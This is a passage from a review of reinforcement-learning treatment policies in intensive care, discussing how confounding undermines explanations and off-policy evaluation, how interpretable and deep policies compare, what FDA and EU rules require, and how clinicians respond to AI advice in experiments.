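There may also be too many attributions to read. A stay of 18 windows with 48 measurements each has 864 inputs, many of them closely related. If blood pressure and lactate carry much of the same information, one network may rely mainly on blood pressure and another on lactate. Their attributions would then differ even when they recommended the same treatment.

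Policies built on transformers offer another kind of explanation, their attention weights on past windows. These weights can direct a doctor to a part of the stay worth rereading. But a high weight does not show whether that window raised or lowered the recommended dose, and later layers may discard the information. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace found in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) that very different attention weights could often produce nearly the same prediction in language tasks.

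A third approach is to train a small decision tree to imitate the network. The tree gives doctors an overview of the whole policy, which attributions for single patients do not. However, the hospital would still be using the network, and the tree can disagree with it. If the tree matches the network in 90% of windows and mismatches are independent across windows, it matches throughout only 15% of 18-window stays. The mismatches are also likely to involve unusual patients, because a small tree has few branches to cover them.

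*Deep reinforcement learning extracts the optimal sepsis treatment policy from treatment records* (2024) describes a policy trained on 16,744 hospital admissions, with an estimated survival rate up to 10.03% higher than under physicians' treatment. The researchers used a related method, a random forest (a collection of many decision trees), to find where the policy and the physicians differed most. The main factors were blood urea nitrogen (a measure of kidney function), age, SOFA score and shock index (heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure).

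The paper presents these factors as information that could help in choosing treatment, but the analysis shows only where the policy and the physicians disagreed, not which was right. All four factors are related to a patient's risk of death, so the disagreement could come from confounding by indication as easily as from a better treatment strategy.

Delphi uses a language model to explain its recommendations. The model receives the patient's measurements, the Q-values, the applicable rules and the relevant guidelines, and writes a justification. Tao and colleagues consider feature rankings too superficial for clinical use, and their explanations do connect a recommendation to a rule that a doctor can dispute. Some of those rules come from clinical guidelines, but others come from a Q-network trained on past treatment. If confounding has biased that network, the language model may write a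 fluent justification for a biased rule. Eight intensive care doctors rated Delphi's decisions as more understandable than those of the original physicians (5.40 against 4.96 out of 7), but the ratings do not measure whether the explanations were correct.

### An accurate explanation of a wrong answer

Even a perfect explanation would have a more basic limit. Suppose the 1,000 patients in the severe and mild example all have high lactate. Add another 1,000 patients with normal lactate, all mildly ill, for whom doctors chose the drug at random. The drug prevents 10 deaths per 100 patients in both groups. With the same reward as before, a network trained on these records would learn the following:

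| | High lactate | Normal lactate |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated value of treating | 16 | 80 |
| Estimated value of not treating | 44 | 60 |
| Estimated advantage of treating | −28 | +20 |
| True advantage of treating | +20 | +20 |

The average estimated advantage is −4. For a patient with high lactate, SHAP would therefore give lactate a contribution of −24, which exactly describes how the network uses it. An imitation tree that withholds the drug if lactate is high and gives it otherwise would be equally accurate.

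Lactate doesn't actually affect how well the drug works. The network relies on it because unrecorded severity influenced treatment only in the high-lactate group. A more precise explanation method would return the same −24, because the current method already describes the Q-function correctly and the Q-function is wrong.

### How readable models can expose confounding

The explanation could still help, because a doctor might ask why the policy withholds a useful drug from patients with high lactate. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a well-known case of this kind. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But another model learned readable rules from the same data, including a rule that asthma lowered the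 risk of death.

Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Pneumonia patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and this treatment reduced their death rate below that of other pneumonia patients. The prediction of lower risk was therefore correct for patients receiving the usual care, but using it to send patients with asthma home would have been dangerous because they would not get that care there. The researchers decided against using the neural network, partly because it might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed.

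Caruana and colleagues later trained a model that adds up separate contributions from each input and from some pairs of inputs, and shows each contribution as a graph. It also associated asthma with lower risk, but doctors could see this in the graph and correct it.

Doctors recognised the asthma error because they already knew the right answer. In sepsis, they often don't know which fluid or vasopressor dose is best, so when a readable policy gives a surprising recommendation, a doctor may not be able to tell whether it reflects confounding or a real improvement on current practice.

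Confounding can also produce a harmful rule that looks sensible. Suppose again that the higher-risk half of the high-lactate group have chosen limited care, but that the drug now causes five extra deaths per 100 patients. The recorded death rates would be 33% with the drug and 52% without it, so the learned rule would be to give the drug when lactate is high. Few doctors would object to that rule, so making the policy readable would not be enough to reveal the error.

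### Tracing an estimate to individual records

Auditors can also examine the data behind a policy's estimated value. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues calculate the influence of each recorded step, which is how much the estimate would change without it:

Iⱼ = V̂₋ⱼ − V̂,

where V̂₋ⱼ is the estimated value after removing step j. They show a doctor any step that changes the estimate by more than 5%, and the doctor judges whether it is typical of real patients. If an influential step leads to a state in which no similar patient received the policy's next treatment, the researchers can reject the evaluation without consulting a doctor.

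Researchers tested a method for flagging influential steps on 346 intensive care stays of patients with low blood pressure, using a version of fitted Q-evaluation that averages over similar patients. The method flagged six of 6,863 steps. One of them changed the policy's estimated value by 29%. It showed a sharp fall in blood pressure that nobody had treated. An intensive care doctor saw that the patient was alert, with normal urine output and otherwise stable blood pressure, and concluded that the reading was either an error or a brief, harmless drop. After the researchers replaced the reading with the previous normal one, the step no longer had a large influence.

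In another flagged step, a patient deteriorated suddenly but the treatment appeared one step later. The doctor attributed the delay to an incorrect timestamp, and moving the treatment one step earlier removed the problem.

These corrections matter because a few bad records can distort an evaluation of thousands of steps. But the method is much less useful against confounding that affects many patients a little. In the severe and mild example, removing one untreated patient who died would change the estimated value of withholding the drug by less than 1%, from 44 to about 44.3, so the audit would flag nobody even though the estimate is badly wrong. Gottesman and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss some evaluation failures. Their exact formulas cover averages over similar patients, linear models and importance sampling, but not deep networks.

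### Inspecting what a policy prefers

In *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024) inspected the learned policies directly. They used 1,118 intensive care admissions of Dutch patients with COVID-19 to learn policies for two ventilator settings, the oxygen concentration and PEEP (the pressure that keeps the lungs from collapsing between breaths). They trained 69,120 networks and derived two policies from each. One always chose the setting with the highest Q-value, while the other could move only one step from the current setting, to avoid abrupt changes.

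Of these 138,240 policies, 17,182 performed well in off-policy evaluation. When the researchers re-evaluated them with different weights on short-term improvements in breathing and on final outcomes such as survival, 44% of those 17,182 did poorly. A policy that looks good under only one weighting is a weak candidate for use, because doctors and patients may reasonably disagree about the weights.

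Next, the researchers plotted the Q-values that the remaining models assigned to each ventilator setting. One model had scored in the top tenth and made clinically reasonable recommendations, but it assigned unusually low values to one combination, moderately high PEEP with 80% to 100% oxygen. Roggeveen and colleagues concluded that this bias could rule the model out for clinical use. The plots did not show what caused the bias. Confounding by indication could lower the values of all high-oxygen settings, since sicker patients need more oxygen, but it does not easily explain why only one combination stood out.

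The researchers also propose a measure for individual patients:

ΔQ = Q(s, a_policy) − Q(s, a_doctor).

A large ΔQ marks a decision where the model estimates a much higher value for its own choice than for the doctor's. The researchers suggest that sudden changes in ΔQ could prompt doctors to reassess a patient. However, both estimates come from the same network. In the high-lactate group, every doctor who gave the helpful drug would see a ΔQ of 28 in favour of withholding it. If a policy always chooses the action with the highest Q-value, ΔQ can never be negative, so it could not show that a doctor had made a better choice.

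### Changing one measurement at a time

Another way to audit a policy is to change a patient's measurements and see how the recommended dose changes. Ren and Liao's version, the Counterfactual Clinical Audit, compares those changes with the sepsis guideline. The decision transformer mentioned earlier failed this audit because it lowered vasopressor doses as lactate rose. A second model, which combined conservative Q-learning, limits on its actions, and weighting for how likely each treatment was, responded consistently with the guideline. Ren and Liao argue that neither prediction error nor fitted Q-evaluation can detect a harmful pattern copied from clinicians. Copying the pattern can even lower prediction error, because the recorded doses follow it too.

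This audit would catch the policy in the first lactate example, which stops giving a helpful drug when lactate is high. It would miss the policy in the second, which gives a harmful drug to the same patients, because that response looks correct to anyone who believes the drug works. The audit can therefore detect when a policy contradicts accepted medical beliefs, but not when those beliefs are wrong. The altered patients may also be unrealistic, since lactate seldom rises while every other measurement stays the same. An odd response could therefore reflect extrapolation to a patient unlike any in the records.

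### What regulators ask for

US law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device, and one condition is that clinicians can check its reasoning. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the current guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), interprets all four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images, signals or patterns. It must use medical information, such as test results, and offer recommendations to a health professional without directing the decision. It must also let that person independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

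A policy that reads hourly vital signs and recommends a vasopressor dose would probably fail this test. FDA treats software that analyses hourly heart rate and oxygen readings for signs of deterioration as analysing a pattern. It also considers independent review unlikely when a decision is urgent, because the clinician has too little time, so even an excellent explanation would not earn the exemption for urgent decisions. In a public briefing, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), FDA officials added that urgency worsens automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated suggestions. The guidance lists software that raises an alarm for sepsis as a device.

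Software for slower decisions can qualify. One example in the guidance is software that reads a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests several options for intravenous fluid, provided that the clinician can review the basis for them. However, FDA has not settled when a decision counts as time-critical, according to *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington. A choice of stroke drugs at discharge might not count as time-critical even if a vasopressor dose does.

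To let clinicians review software's advice independently, FDA recommends that developers describe the algorithm, its data and its validation in plain language, and tell the clinician when inputs are missing or unexpected. In one of FDA's examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the test for independent review partly because doctors cannot see which variables most influenced the advice. SHAP could list those variables, but in the first lactate example the list would be accurate and the advice would still be harmful.

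FDA also recommends that the inputs not omit material information. Read strictly, this might cover an unmeasured confounder, but the guidance's examples of unknowns are missing, corrupted or unexpected values. Software can detect those, but it cannot alert a doctor to a bedside impression that nobody recorded.

If a policy fails the test, its software remains under the FDA's oversight as a medical device, and the agency can examine evidence of its safety and effectiveness. Failing does not ban the policy. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency plans to finalise more detailed guidance on marketing submissions and lifecycle management for AI-enabled devices in fiscal 2027.

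The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on providers of systems it classes as high-risk, which can include medical devices. Once those duties apply, providers will have to make these systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output, and design them so that the people overseeing them can disregard or override it. To do this well, a doctor still needs some way to tell when the advice is wrong.

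## Interpretable treatment policies and what they cost

Doctors can check a treatment policy more easily when it is a short list of rules or a small decision tree, because they can see every measurement that affects the advice and judge whether it should. But patients may do less well under a simple policy than under a neural network. Researchers have built readable policies in several ways, and a few have compared them with neural network policies on the same patients.

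### Decision lists

Zhang, Laber and colleagues (2016), in *Interpretable Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, write a policy as a list of if-then clauses. A made-up list for sepsis might read:

- If mean blood pressure is below 65 and lactate is above 4, give a vasopressor.
- Otherwise, if urine output is low, give fluid.
- Otherwise, give neither.

Each clause can use at most two measurements, and the researchers limit the length of the list.

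Training begins with a flexible model, which estimates a Q-function, Q̂, from the full record. The algorithm then looks for a first clause of the form "if the patient is in group R, give treatment a", and lets the flexible model choose for everyone else. Using one treatment for the whole group lowers the estimated average outcome by

(1/n) Σᵢ 1(xᵢ ∈ R) [maxₐ′ Q̂(xᵢ, a′) − Q̂(xᵢ, a)],

where xᵢ is the record of patient i, n is the number of patients, and 1(·) equals 1 for patients in R and 0 for others. Zhang and colleagues call this the price paid for interpretability. Suppose R contains 40% of patients, and the flexible model's choices for them have an average value of 62, compared with 59 for the single treatment. The price is then 0.4 × 3, or 1.2 points.

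The algorithm searches for a clause that loses little expected value, favouring clauses that cover many patients and use few measurements. It then repeats the search among the remaining patients until the list covers everyone. If there are several decisions, it works backwards from the last one, as Q-learning does. It values each earlier decision on the assumption that later care will follow the list, so the earlier rules account for the simplicity of the later ones.

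### Matching a patient to similar past patients

A doctor may find it easier to judge a recommendation based on a group of similar patients than one based on a formula. Parikh, Lanners and colleagues (2023), in *Safe and Interpretable Estimation of Optimal Treatment Regimes*, developed a method that bases its recommendations on similar patients, using data on 995 critically ill patients who had seizures or similar abnormal brain activity.

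For each patient, they first fitted a small pharmacological model of how quickly the body clears a drug and how well the drug suppresses the abnormal activity. They also summarised each patient's care as a dosing rule. For the sedative propofol, the rule relates the dose to the amount of abnormal activity over the past 1, 6 and 12 hours.

Next, they measured the distance between patients i and k as

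d(i, k) = Σⱼ mⱼ (vᵢⱼ − vₖⱼ)²,

where vᵢⱼ is characteristic j of patient i. The weight mⱼ is larger for characteristics that better predict the outcome. For each new patient, the method finds the nearest past patients and interpolates between the dosing rules of those who did well.

A doctor can look through the matched group and object if the patients are not alike. *Effects of Epileptiform Activity on Discharge Outcome in Critically Ill Patients* (2022) also matches patients on their characteristics rather than their probability of treatment. Groups matched on that probability would be harder for a doctor to assess, because two patients can have the same probability for very different reasons.

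The results favoured lower doses for mild, brief activity and aggressive treatment for severe cases, with more caution for patients with dementia or other cognitive impairment. Parikh and colleagues report that the method performed at least as well as black-box methods. The method assumes that doctors chose drugs mainly because of recorded characteristics, and that their dosing was already close to optimal. If doctors acted on hidden severity, patients who did well could be a misleading guide to treatment. In the earlier example, where doctors gave a helpful drug mostly to severe patients, 360 of the 650 survivors had not received it.

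### Grouping patients into states

*Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reduced the record to 60 patient states. Loop diuretics make the kidneys remove excess fluid, and doctors differ on when to start and stop them. The study used 36,570 admissions to Michigan Medicine between 2015 and 2019, all of adults who came through the emergency department and needed oxygen within a day. The policy, built with a pipeline called PROP-RL, recommends once a day whether to give a diuretic. Most of its time windows end at 6 a.m., just before ward rounds, so the state describes the patient before that day's decision.

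A neural network compressed 243 features into a shorter summary, and a clustering algorithm sorted the summaries into states. The researchers then calculated the best policy from the transitions between states, much as the AI Clinician's developers did, but they added batch-constrained learning and a penalty for uncertainty. They also left the decision to the doctor wherever the choice seemed to make little difference.

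The final policy deferred in 36 states and recommended the doctors' majority choice in 22. In the other two, it always recommended a diuretic, which doctors had given about a third of the time. The researchers tested it on 6,805 admissions from 2019.

| Test patients | Mortality under current care | Estimated mortality under the policy | Reduction in percentage points (95% interval) | Effective sample size |
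|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 6,805 admissions | 6.22% | 5.70% | 0.52 (−0.03 to 1.05) | 3,168 |
| 2,152 admissions that included either of the two states | 3.80% | 2.22% | 1.58 (0.38 to 2.75) | 550 |

These effective sample sizes are far larger than in most sepsis studies, mainly because the policy often leaves the decision to the doctor. When policies could not do this, none reached an effective sample size of 10% of the validation data. When the researchers kept this option but used only one split of the data and one way of grouping patients, the worst resulting policy had an estimated mortality of 7.46%, higher than under current care.

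The larger benefit may still be partly due to confounding. Patients in the two states were older than average, with signs of excess fluid and mild kidney impairment. Doctors may have withheld diuretics from those who seemed too frail to tolerate them, which would make diuretics look better than they are. Lee, Tang and colleagues acknowledge that some confounding may remain.

Doctors could read this policy as a table with 60 rows, but they would need the neural network to find a patient's row. The study did not compare the policy with a fully deep one, so it doesn't show how much the grouping reduced performance.

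### Following the most common treatment

Researchers can also build a policy from what clinicians usually do. In *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025) train decision trees to predict which treatment a clinician will choose. Each tree uses yes-or-no questions to sort patients into leaves, which are groups of patients whom clinicians treated similarly. The simplest policy gives everyone in a leaf the most common treatment in that leaf.

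For chronic illness, a single tree mostly learns that patients stay on their current drug. The researchers therefore used one tree to predict the first treatment, another to predict whether a patient switches, and a third to predict the new drug. In rheumatoid arthritis, the second tree showed a pattern that a rheumatologist can easily check: patients often switched after a period on no drugs or only conventional ones, especially if their disease was active.

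A less strict version of the policy allows the k most common treatments, in the same proportions as clinicians gave them:

π(a | s) = π_b(a | s) / Z_k,

where Z_k is the share of patients in the leaf who received any of those k treatments. All other treatments have a probability of 0.

Staying this close to practice makes off-policy evaluation more reliable, because the importance weight for each decision is only π / π_b = 1/Z_k. If the three most common doses cover 80% of cases, the weight is 1.25. Over six decisions, 26% of patients match the policy every time, each with a weight of 3.8. If a policy always recommended doses that clinicians gave 4% of the time, only about one patient in 244 million would match at all six decisions. Fitted Q-evaluation is also more reliable because it extrapolates less.

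Another version uses recorded outcomes. Among the k most common treatments in a leaf, it picks the one whose recipients did best on average.

Matsson and colleagues compared these policies with deep ones on two datasets. The first was a US registry of 1,565 arthritis patients starting their first biologic or targeted drug, with eight treatment options. The reward was 10 minus the disease activity score at the next visit, so a value above 0 means low disease activity. The second had 11,482 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, with 25 dose combinations over the first 24 hours and a final reward of +100 for survival or −100 for death. The table gives average values from weighted importance sampling over 50 random splits, with the middle half of the results in brackets. ESS is the effective sample size.

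| Policy | Arthritis value | ESS | Sepsis value | ESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | −1.1 (−1.2 to −1.0) | 779 | 71.6 (70.7 to 72.2) | 2,297 |
| Most common treatment | 0.7 (0.4 to 0.8) | 406 | 74.1 (66.8 to 82.9) | 64 |
| Three most common | −0.5 (−0.6 to −0.2) | 639 | 75.1 (73.7 to 76.6) | 629 |
| Best outcome among those three | 3.2 (0.8 to 4.1) | 17 | 85.3 (68.5 to 95.5) | 6.9 |
| Deep Q-learning | 0.0 (−4.3 to 3.0) | 5.3 | 89.3 (70.9 to 98.9) | 1.7 |
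| Batch-constrained Q-learning | −1.8 (−4.6 to 0.4) | 7.3 | 83.0 (76.3 to 88.2) | 19 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −0.9 (−5.3 to 1.2) | 5.7 | 67.3 (34.4 to 85.2) | 6.5 |
| Random treatment | 1.7 (−4.8 to 5.1) | 1.3 | 97.9 (59.7 to 99.6) | 1.6 |

In arthritis, the policy of giving the most common treatment had a clearly higher estimated value than current care, equal to 1.8 points less disease activity per visit. In sepsis, the same policy's results varied too much between splits to show an improvement.

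Some of these estimates mean little. The random policy's sepsis value of 97.9 corresponds to 99% survival, compared with 86% under clinicians, but the estimate is based on the equivalent of 1.6 patients. The high score for deep Q-learning is based on about the same number.

Estimates for policies close to current practice have less random error, but they can still be confounded. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 patients with the same record are severely ill and 700 are mildly ill. As before, doctors give the drug to 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones, and it prevents ten deaths per 100 treated patients in both groups. A policy that follows the most common choice would treat nobody, because most of these patients go untreated. Of the 620 untreated patients, 23.9% died, compared with 28.2% of all patients under current care. The policy therefore appears to lower mortality, but it would raise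 it to 32%. When a treatment is uncommon because doctors keep it for unusually ill patients, a policy that drops it will look better than it is.

Matsson and colleagues warn about this kind of bias, particularly for the version that uses outcomes. The trees are also interpretable only to a degree, since the researchers considered trees up to nine levels deep.

### A decision tree for ventilation

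In *Matching-Based Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning Applied to Mechanical Ventilation*, Lee, Mahendra and Aswani (2025) directly discuss the drawbacks of interpretability. They trained decision trees and a deep policy on 10,739 periods of ventilation in MIMIC-III. The policies set the size of each breath, the pressure between breaths and the oxygen concentration. The reward was the rise in a patient's blood oxygen saturation, as long as saturation stayed below 95%, minus penalties for very large breaths or high oxygen concentrations, which can injure patients.

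The researchers trained the tree with a form of Q-learning in which all patients in a leaf share the same Q-values. The algorithm splits a leaf when the split would raise the estimated value enough. They trained the deep policy with conservative Q-learning. To compare the two policies, they simulated patients by averaging what had happened next to similar patients on similar settings.

| Result in simulation | Tree, 3 levels | Tree, 5 levels | Deep policy |
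|---|---|---|---|
| Stays ending with saturation of 95% or more | 99.03% | 99.70% | 99.87% |
| Average change in saturation, for stays ending below 95% | −1.19 | −1.87 | +0.63 |
| Time steps with a high oxygen concentration | 0% | 0% | 11.75% |

The researchers describe the trees as comparable to deep methods overall, but less effective for patients who need aggressive settings. The second row seems to support this, since saturation fell under the trees and rose under the deep policy. But the test set had about 2,150 stays, so if the researchers simulated each one once, the average for the deep policy comes from about three stays and the average for the five-level tree from about six. The two averages may also come from different patients. The difference is too uncertain to count as a measured loss of effectiveness.

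Other evaluation methods gave conflicting results. Fitted Q-evaluation favoured the deep policies, while importance sampling gave a particularly low score to a deep policy trained without the penalties. The researchers' own simulation favoured policies trained with penalties, whether deep or not.

One clear advantage of the tree was that doctors could read its rules. It relied heavily on blood carbon dioxide, with cut-offs at 19.5 and 92.1 mmHg. The researchers noted that clinicians aim for very different levels (normal is about 35 to 45), so a doctor would question the rule immediately. The deep policy may contain equally strange rules that nobody can read.

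### Networks with readable parts

Some recent systems keep a neural network and add parts that doctors can read. In *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment*, Kumar, Saran and colleagues (2026) sort patients into risk groups, then use a network with attention weights to choose between fluid, a vasopressor, both or neither. Two other models can override the network when they predict with high confidence what a clinician would do. A language model then writes a reason for the choice.

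The combined system had an accuracy of 83%, compared with 80% for the attention network alone and 60% for batch-constrained Q-learning. Accuracy here means agreement with the recorded treatment, so training a model to predict clinicians' choices should raise it. It does not measure whether patients would do better, and the study includes no off-policy evaluation.

The risk groups are easy to read but could be dangerous. The system treats low-risk patients as needing no intervention, but their risk may have been low because they received treatment. This is the same mistake as sending home pneumonia patients who have asthma. The attention weights and written reasons are post-hoc explanations, so doctors still can't read the full decision rule.

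Delphi, the system by Tao and colleagues, chooses treatments by combining support from written rules with the network's Q-values. One rule recommends a medium vasopressor dose if blood pressure is low and lactate is high. In the researchers' example, a patient meets the first condition to a degree of 0.9 and the second to a degree of 0.7, and the confidence in the rule is 0.8. The rule's support for the dose is therefore 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.5.

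Removing the rules lowered Delphi's doubly robust estimate from 1.29 to 0.71, but slightly raised an importance sampling estimate that averages over resampled patients, from 0.78 to 0.80. So it is unclear whether the rules improved the policy, though the results don't consistently show that they made it worse.

### The measured gap

The next table compares readable and deep models on the same data. The readable policy from Matsson and colleagues gives the most common treatment, and the one from Lee, Mahendra and Aswani is the five-level tree. Matsson and colleagues also tested how well each type of model predicted clinicians' choices, measured by AUROC, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

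| Study and measure | Readable | Deep |
|---|---|---|
| Matsson and colleagues, arthritis value | 0.7 | −1.8 to 0.0 |
| Matsson and colleagues, sepsis value | 74.1 | 67.3 to 89.3 |
| Matsson and colleagues, predicting arthritis treatment | 94.9 | 91.8 |
| Matsson and colleagues, predicting sepsis treatment | 86.8 | 88.1 |
| Lee, Mahendra and Aswani, stays ending with saturation of 95% or more | 99.70% | 99.87% |

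Only the prediction scores are measured against a known answer, and they show how well a model describes current care, not how well it would treat patients. The other rows rely on off-policy evaluation, so confounding can create or hide a performance gap between models.

In the lactate example from the previous section, a network learns to withhold a helpful drug from the half of patients with high lactate and give it to the rest. Its true average value is 50, compared with 60 for a one-line rule that gives everyone the drug. The rule does better because it ignores lactate, so it can't withhold the drug from patients with high lactate. The estimated values reverse this ranking, with 62 for the network and 48 for the rule, so the interpretable policy appears to be 14 points worse.

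Confounding can also hide a real loss in performance from using an interpretable policy. If it cancels out the apparent benefit of a drug that helps only some patients, singling those patients out will not improve a network's estimated performance, and a rule that does not distinguish them will seem just as good.

### When simplicity adds confounding

Simplifying a policy can also create confounding that researchers could have corrected using the original record. Suppose the hospital in the severe and mild example did record severity, but the policy's tree divides patients only by blood pressure, which is the same for all 1,000 of them. They all fall into one leaf, and severity is again an unmeasured confounder for the model, so the tree withholds a drug that helps everyone.

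The ventilation tree is vulnerable to this because patients in a leaf share their Q-values. With three levels, it has at most eight leaves, and it ignores any recorded differences between patients in the same leaf. Lee, Mahendra and Aswani criticise earlier studies for losing detail by grouping patients, but the tree's leaves also group patients. PROP-RL's 60 states carry a similar risk, although plots showed that they did separate patients by how likely doctors were to give a diuretic.

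Matsson and colleagues reduce the problem by choosing splits that predict treatment. If every patient in a leaf had the same chance of each treatment, recorded differences between patients could not confound the comparison, but a leaf in a small tree only approximates this condition.

Decision lists work better because the algorithm estimates treatment effects from the full record before simplifying the rule. In the example, the flexible model would correctly estimate that the drug prevents ten deaths per 100 patients at either level of severity. The algorithm could then reduce the policy to "treat everyone" without losing any of that benefit. Kim and colleagues applied the same principle to variables that are missing at the bedside. Neither approach helps with unrecorded confounders.

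### Does there have to be a trade-off?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and one of Parikh's co-authors, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that people often assume a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability without evidence. An explanation that always agreed with the black box could replace it, so a simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. Rudin also argued that when many models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. She concluded that developers should not use a black box for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable model performs as well.

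Rudin's argument seems to apply to treatment policies. Gottesman and colleagues found that retraining a sepsis policy can produce very different rules, and that an evaluation can hardly show which is best. A hospital that chose a readable policy from such a set would give up no demonstrable benefit. However, the policies may differ in ways that cannot be detected from the few dozen patients whose treatment matched a given policy. Rudin's main examples were also predictions, such as whether a defendant would be arrested again, which can be checked against later events in a way that treatment choices cannot.

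The case for deep models is strongest when the state is a long and irregular history. A network can find patterns on its own, whereas a tree can use a trend, such as the change in lactate over six hours, only if someone has defined it in advance. The prediction scores give some support to this case, since a recurrent network that read the full history predicted sepsis treatment slightly better than the trees did. It did worse than the trees for arthritis, where a few facts about past treatment were enough. The sepsis comparison did not fully test the network's advantage, because both models received data in regular four-hour windows.

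Networks can also read clinical notes, which may contain confounders that numerical fields omit. A hospital could still keep its policy readable by using the network to turn notes into named facts, such as "has moved to comfort care", and then choosing the treatment from those facts with a short list of rules. If the network misread a note, the patient's doctor could see which fact was wrong and correct it.

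## How clinicians respond to recommendations and explanations

A readable rule or a post-hoc explanation can protect patients only if clinicians use it to reject bad advice. In experiments with intensive care doctors, AI advice changed the doses they prescribed, and explanations made the advice seem more useful. But no experiment has shown that explanations help doctors reject bad treatment advice. Most of the experiments gave doctors about the same information as the model, which removed their main advantage over a confounded policy, access to information the model lacks.

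### Advice with and without an explanation

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose fluid and vasopressor doses for sepsis patients described on a computer. Each doctor saw 16 cases drawn from 24 patients. In each case they saw either no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, the AI Clinician's dose, or the AI Clinician's dose with a ranking of the measurements behind it. The table shows how far the average dose moved from the dose doctors chose without advice.

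| Information shown | Fluid (ml per hour) | Vasopressor (µg/kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (p = 0.872) | 0.04 (p = 0.201) |
| AI dose | 90 (p = 0.002) | 0.05 (p = 0.010) |
| AI dose with explanation | 85 (p = 0.007) | 0.05 (p = 0.002) |

These differences are absolute values, so they partly reflect ordinary variation between doctors. But doses changed about as much without the explanation as with it. Doctors rated the explanations about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and those who gave higher ratings did not follow the explained advice more closely.

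Some doctors objected that the listed measurements made no physiological sense. Nagendran and colleagues see a paradox here. A learned policy is supposed to find patterns that doctors have missed, but doctors may distrust an explanation because it shows such a pattern. Their distrust would be justified if the pattern came from confounding.

The experiment measured how much the advice influenced clinicians' doses, and nobody knows whether the changes would have helped patients. Nagendran and colleagues cite other studies in which the advice was known to be wrong. In one, only 10% of 50 general practitioners disagreed with the advice about a skin problem. In another, explanations did not protect clinicians from deliberately poor advice about psychiatric drugs.

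### Unsafe advice in a simulated ward

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) placed 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed six sepsis patients. For each one, they chose doses for the next hour, saw a recommendation with four kinds of explanation, and chose again. They also said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it.

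The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves. Each doctor saw four safe ones and two unsafe ones. One unsafe recommendation was to dramatically increase vasopressors for a patient with infected, leaky heart valves and high blood pressure.

Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92% if it includes doctors who asked for a second opinion. Junior doctors asked for one more often than senior doctors (70% against 28%). The 95% interval for the 83% figure runs from 75% to 91%, but it was calculated as if the 76 unsafe trials were independent, even though each doctor contributed two.

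In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse then tried up to three times, following a script, to persuade the doctor to accept the recommendation. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, changed their minds and accepted it. With so few doctors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 18%.

Nineteen of the doctors also provided usable eye-tracking data, which Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*. Doctors made an average of 962 fixations, or pauses of the gaze on one spot, on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. For the explanations, the averages were 94 with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but the study was too small to tell whether that difference was real. Doctors' ratings of the explanations did not match how much they looked at them. The researchers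 also report that doctors did not go back to the chart or monitor to find out what was wrong when the advice was unsafe.

The study was a weak test of explanations. Every recommendation came with explanations, so the study cannot show how many unsafe doses doctors would have stopped without them. The safe and unsafe versions of each case also had the same explanations, so the content could hardly help doctors tell the two apart.

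The unsafe doses in the eye-tracking paper were deliberately extreme, and doctors in a pilot agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels. A confounded policy can make less obvious mistakes, such as withholding a useful drug from a patient whose recorded measurements look acceptable. Doctors who had only the record would probably catch fewer of these mistakes.

### Accepting part of the advice

A doctor given a recommendation for two drugs can follow part of it rather than accept or reject the whole. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023), 24 intensive care clinicians thought aloud over video while deciding how to treat four real, anonymised sepsis patients. The researchers had retrained the AI Clinician on MIMIC-IV and picked moments when its advice differed from what most clinicians had done in similar cases.

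Each clinician treated one patient without advice, one with a written recommendation, one with a written recommendation and a chart of influential measurements, and one with a ranked list of five possible treatments. The list also showed how often clinicians had given each treatment to similar patients.

Seven clinicians ignored the advice in every case. Twelve negotiated, for example by accepting the fluid but not the vasopressor, changing the dose, or waiting a couple of hours to see whether fluid alone was enough. Three accepted or rejected the whole recommendation depending on how sure they were, and two always accepted at least part of it. The advice did not influence 45 of the 72 decisions made with it. Seniority did not explain these differences, and the two most trusting clinicians were both senior doctors.

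Clinicians' choices matched both parts of the recommendation about 42% of the time, whichever display they saw. Without seeing any advice, they had matched it 33% of the time. Most of the agreement would therefore have happened without the advice, which is another reason to be careful with concordance analysis.

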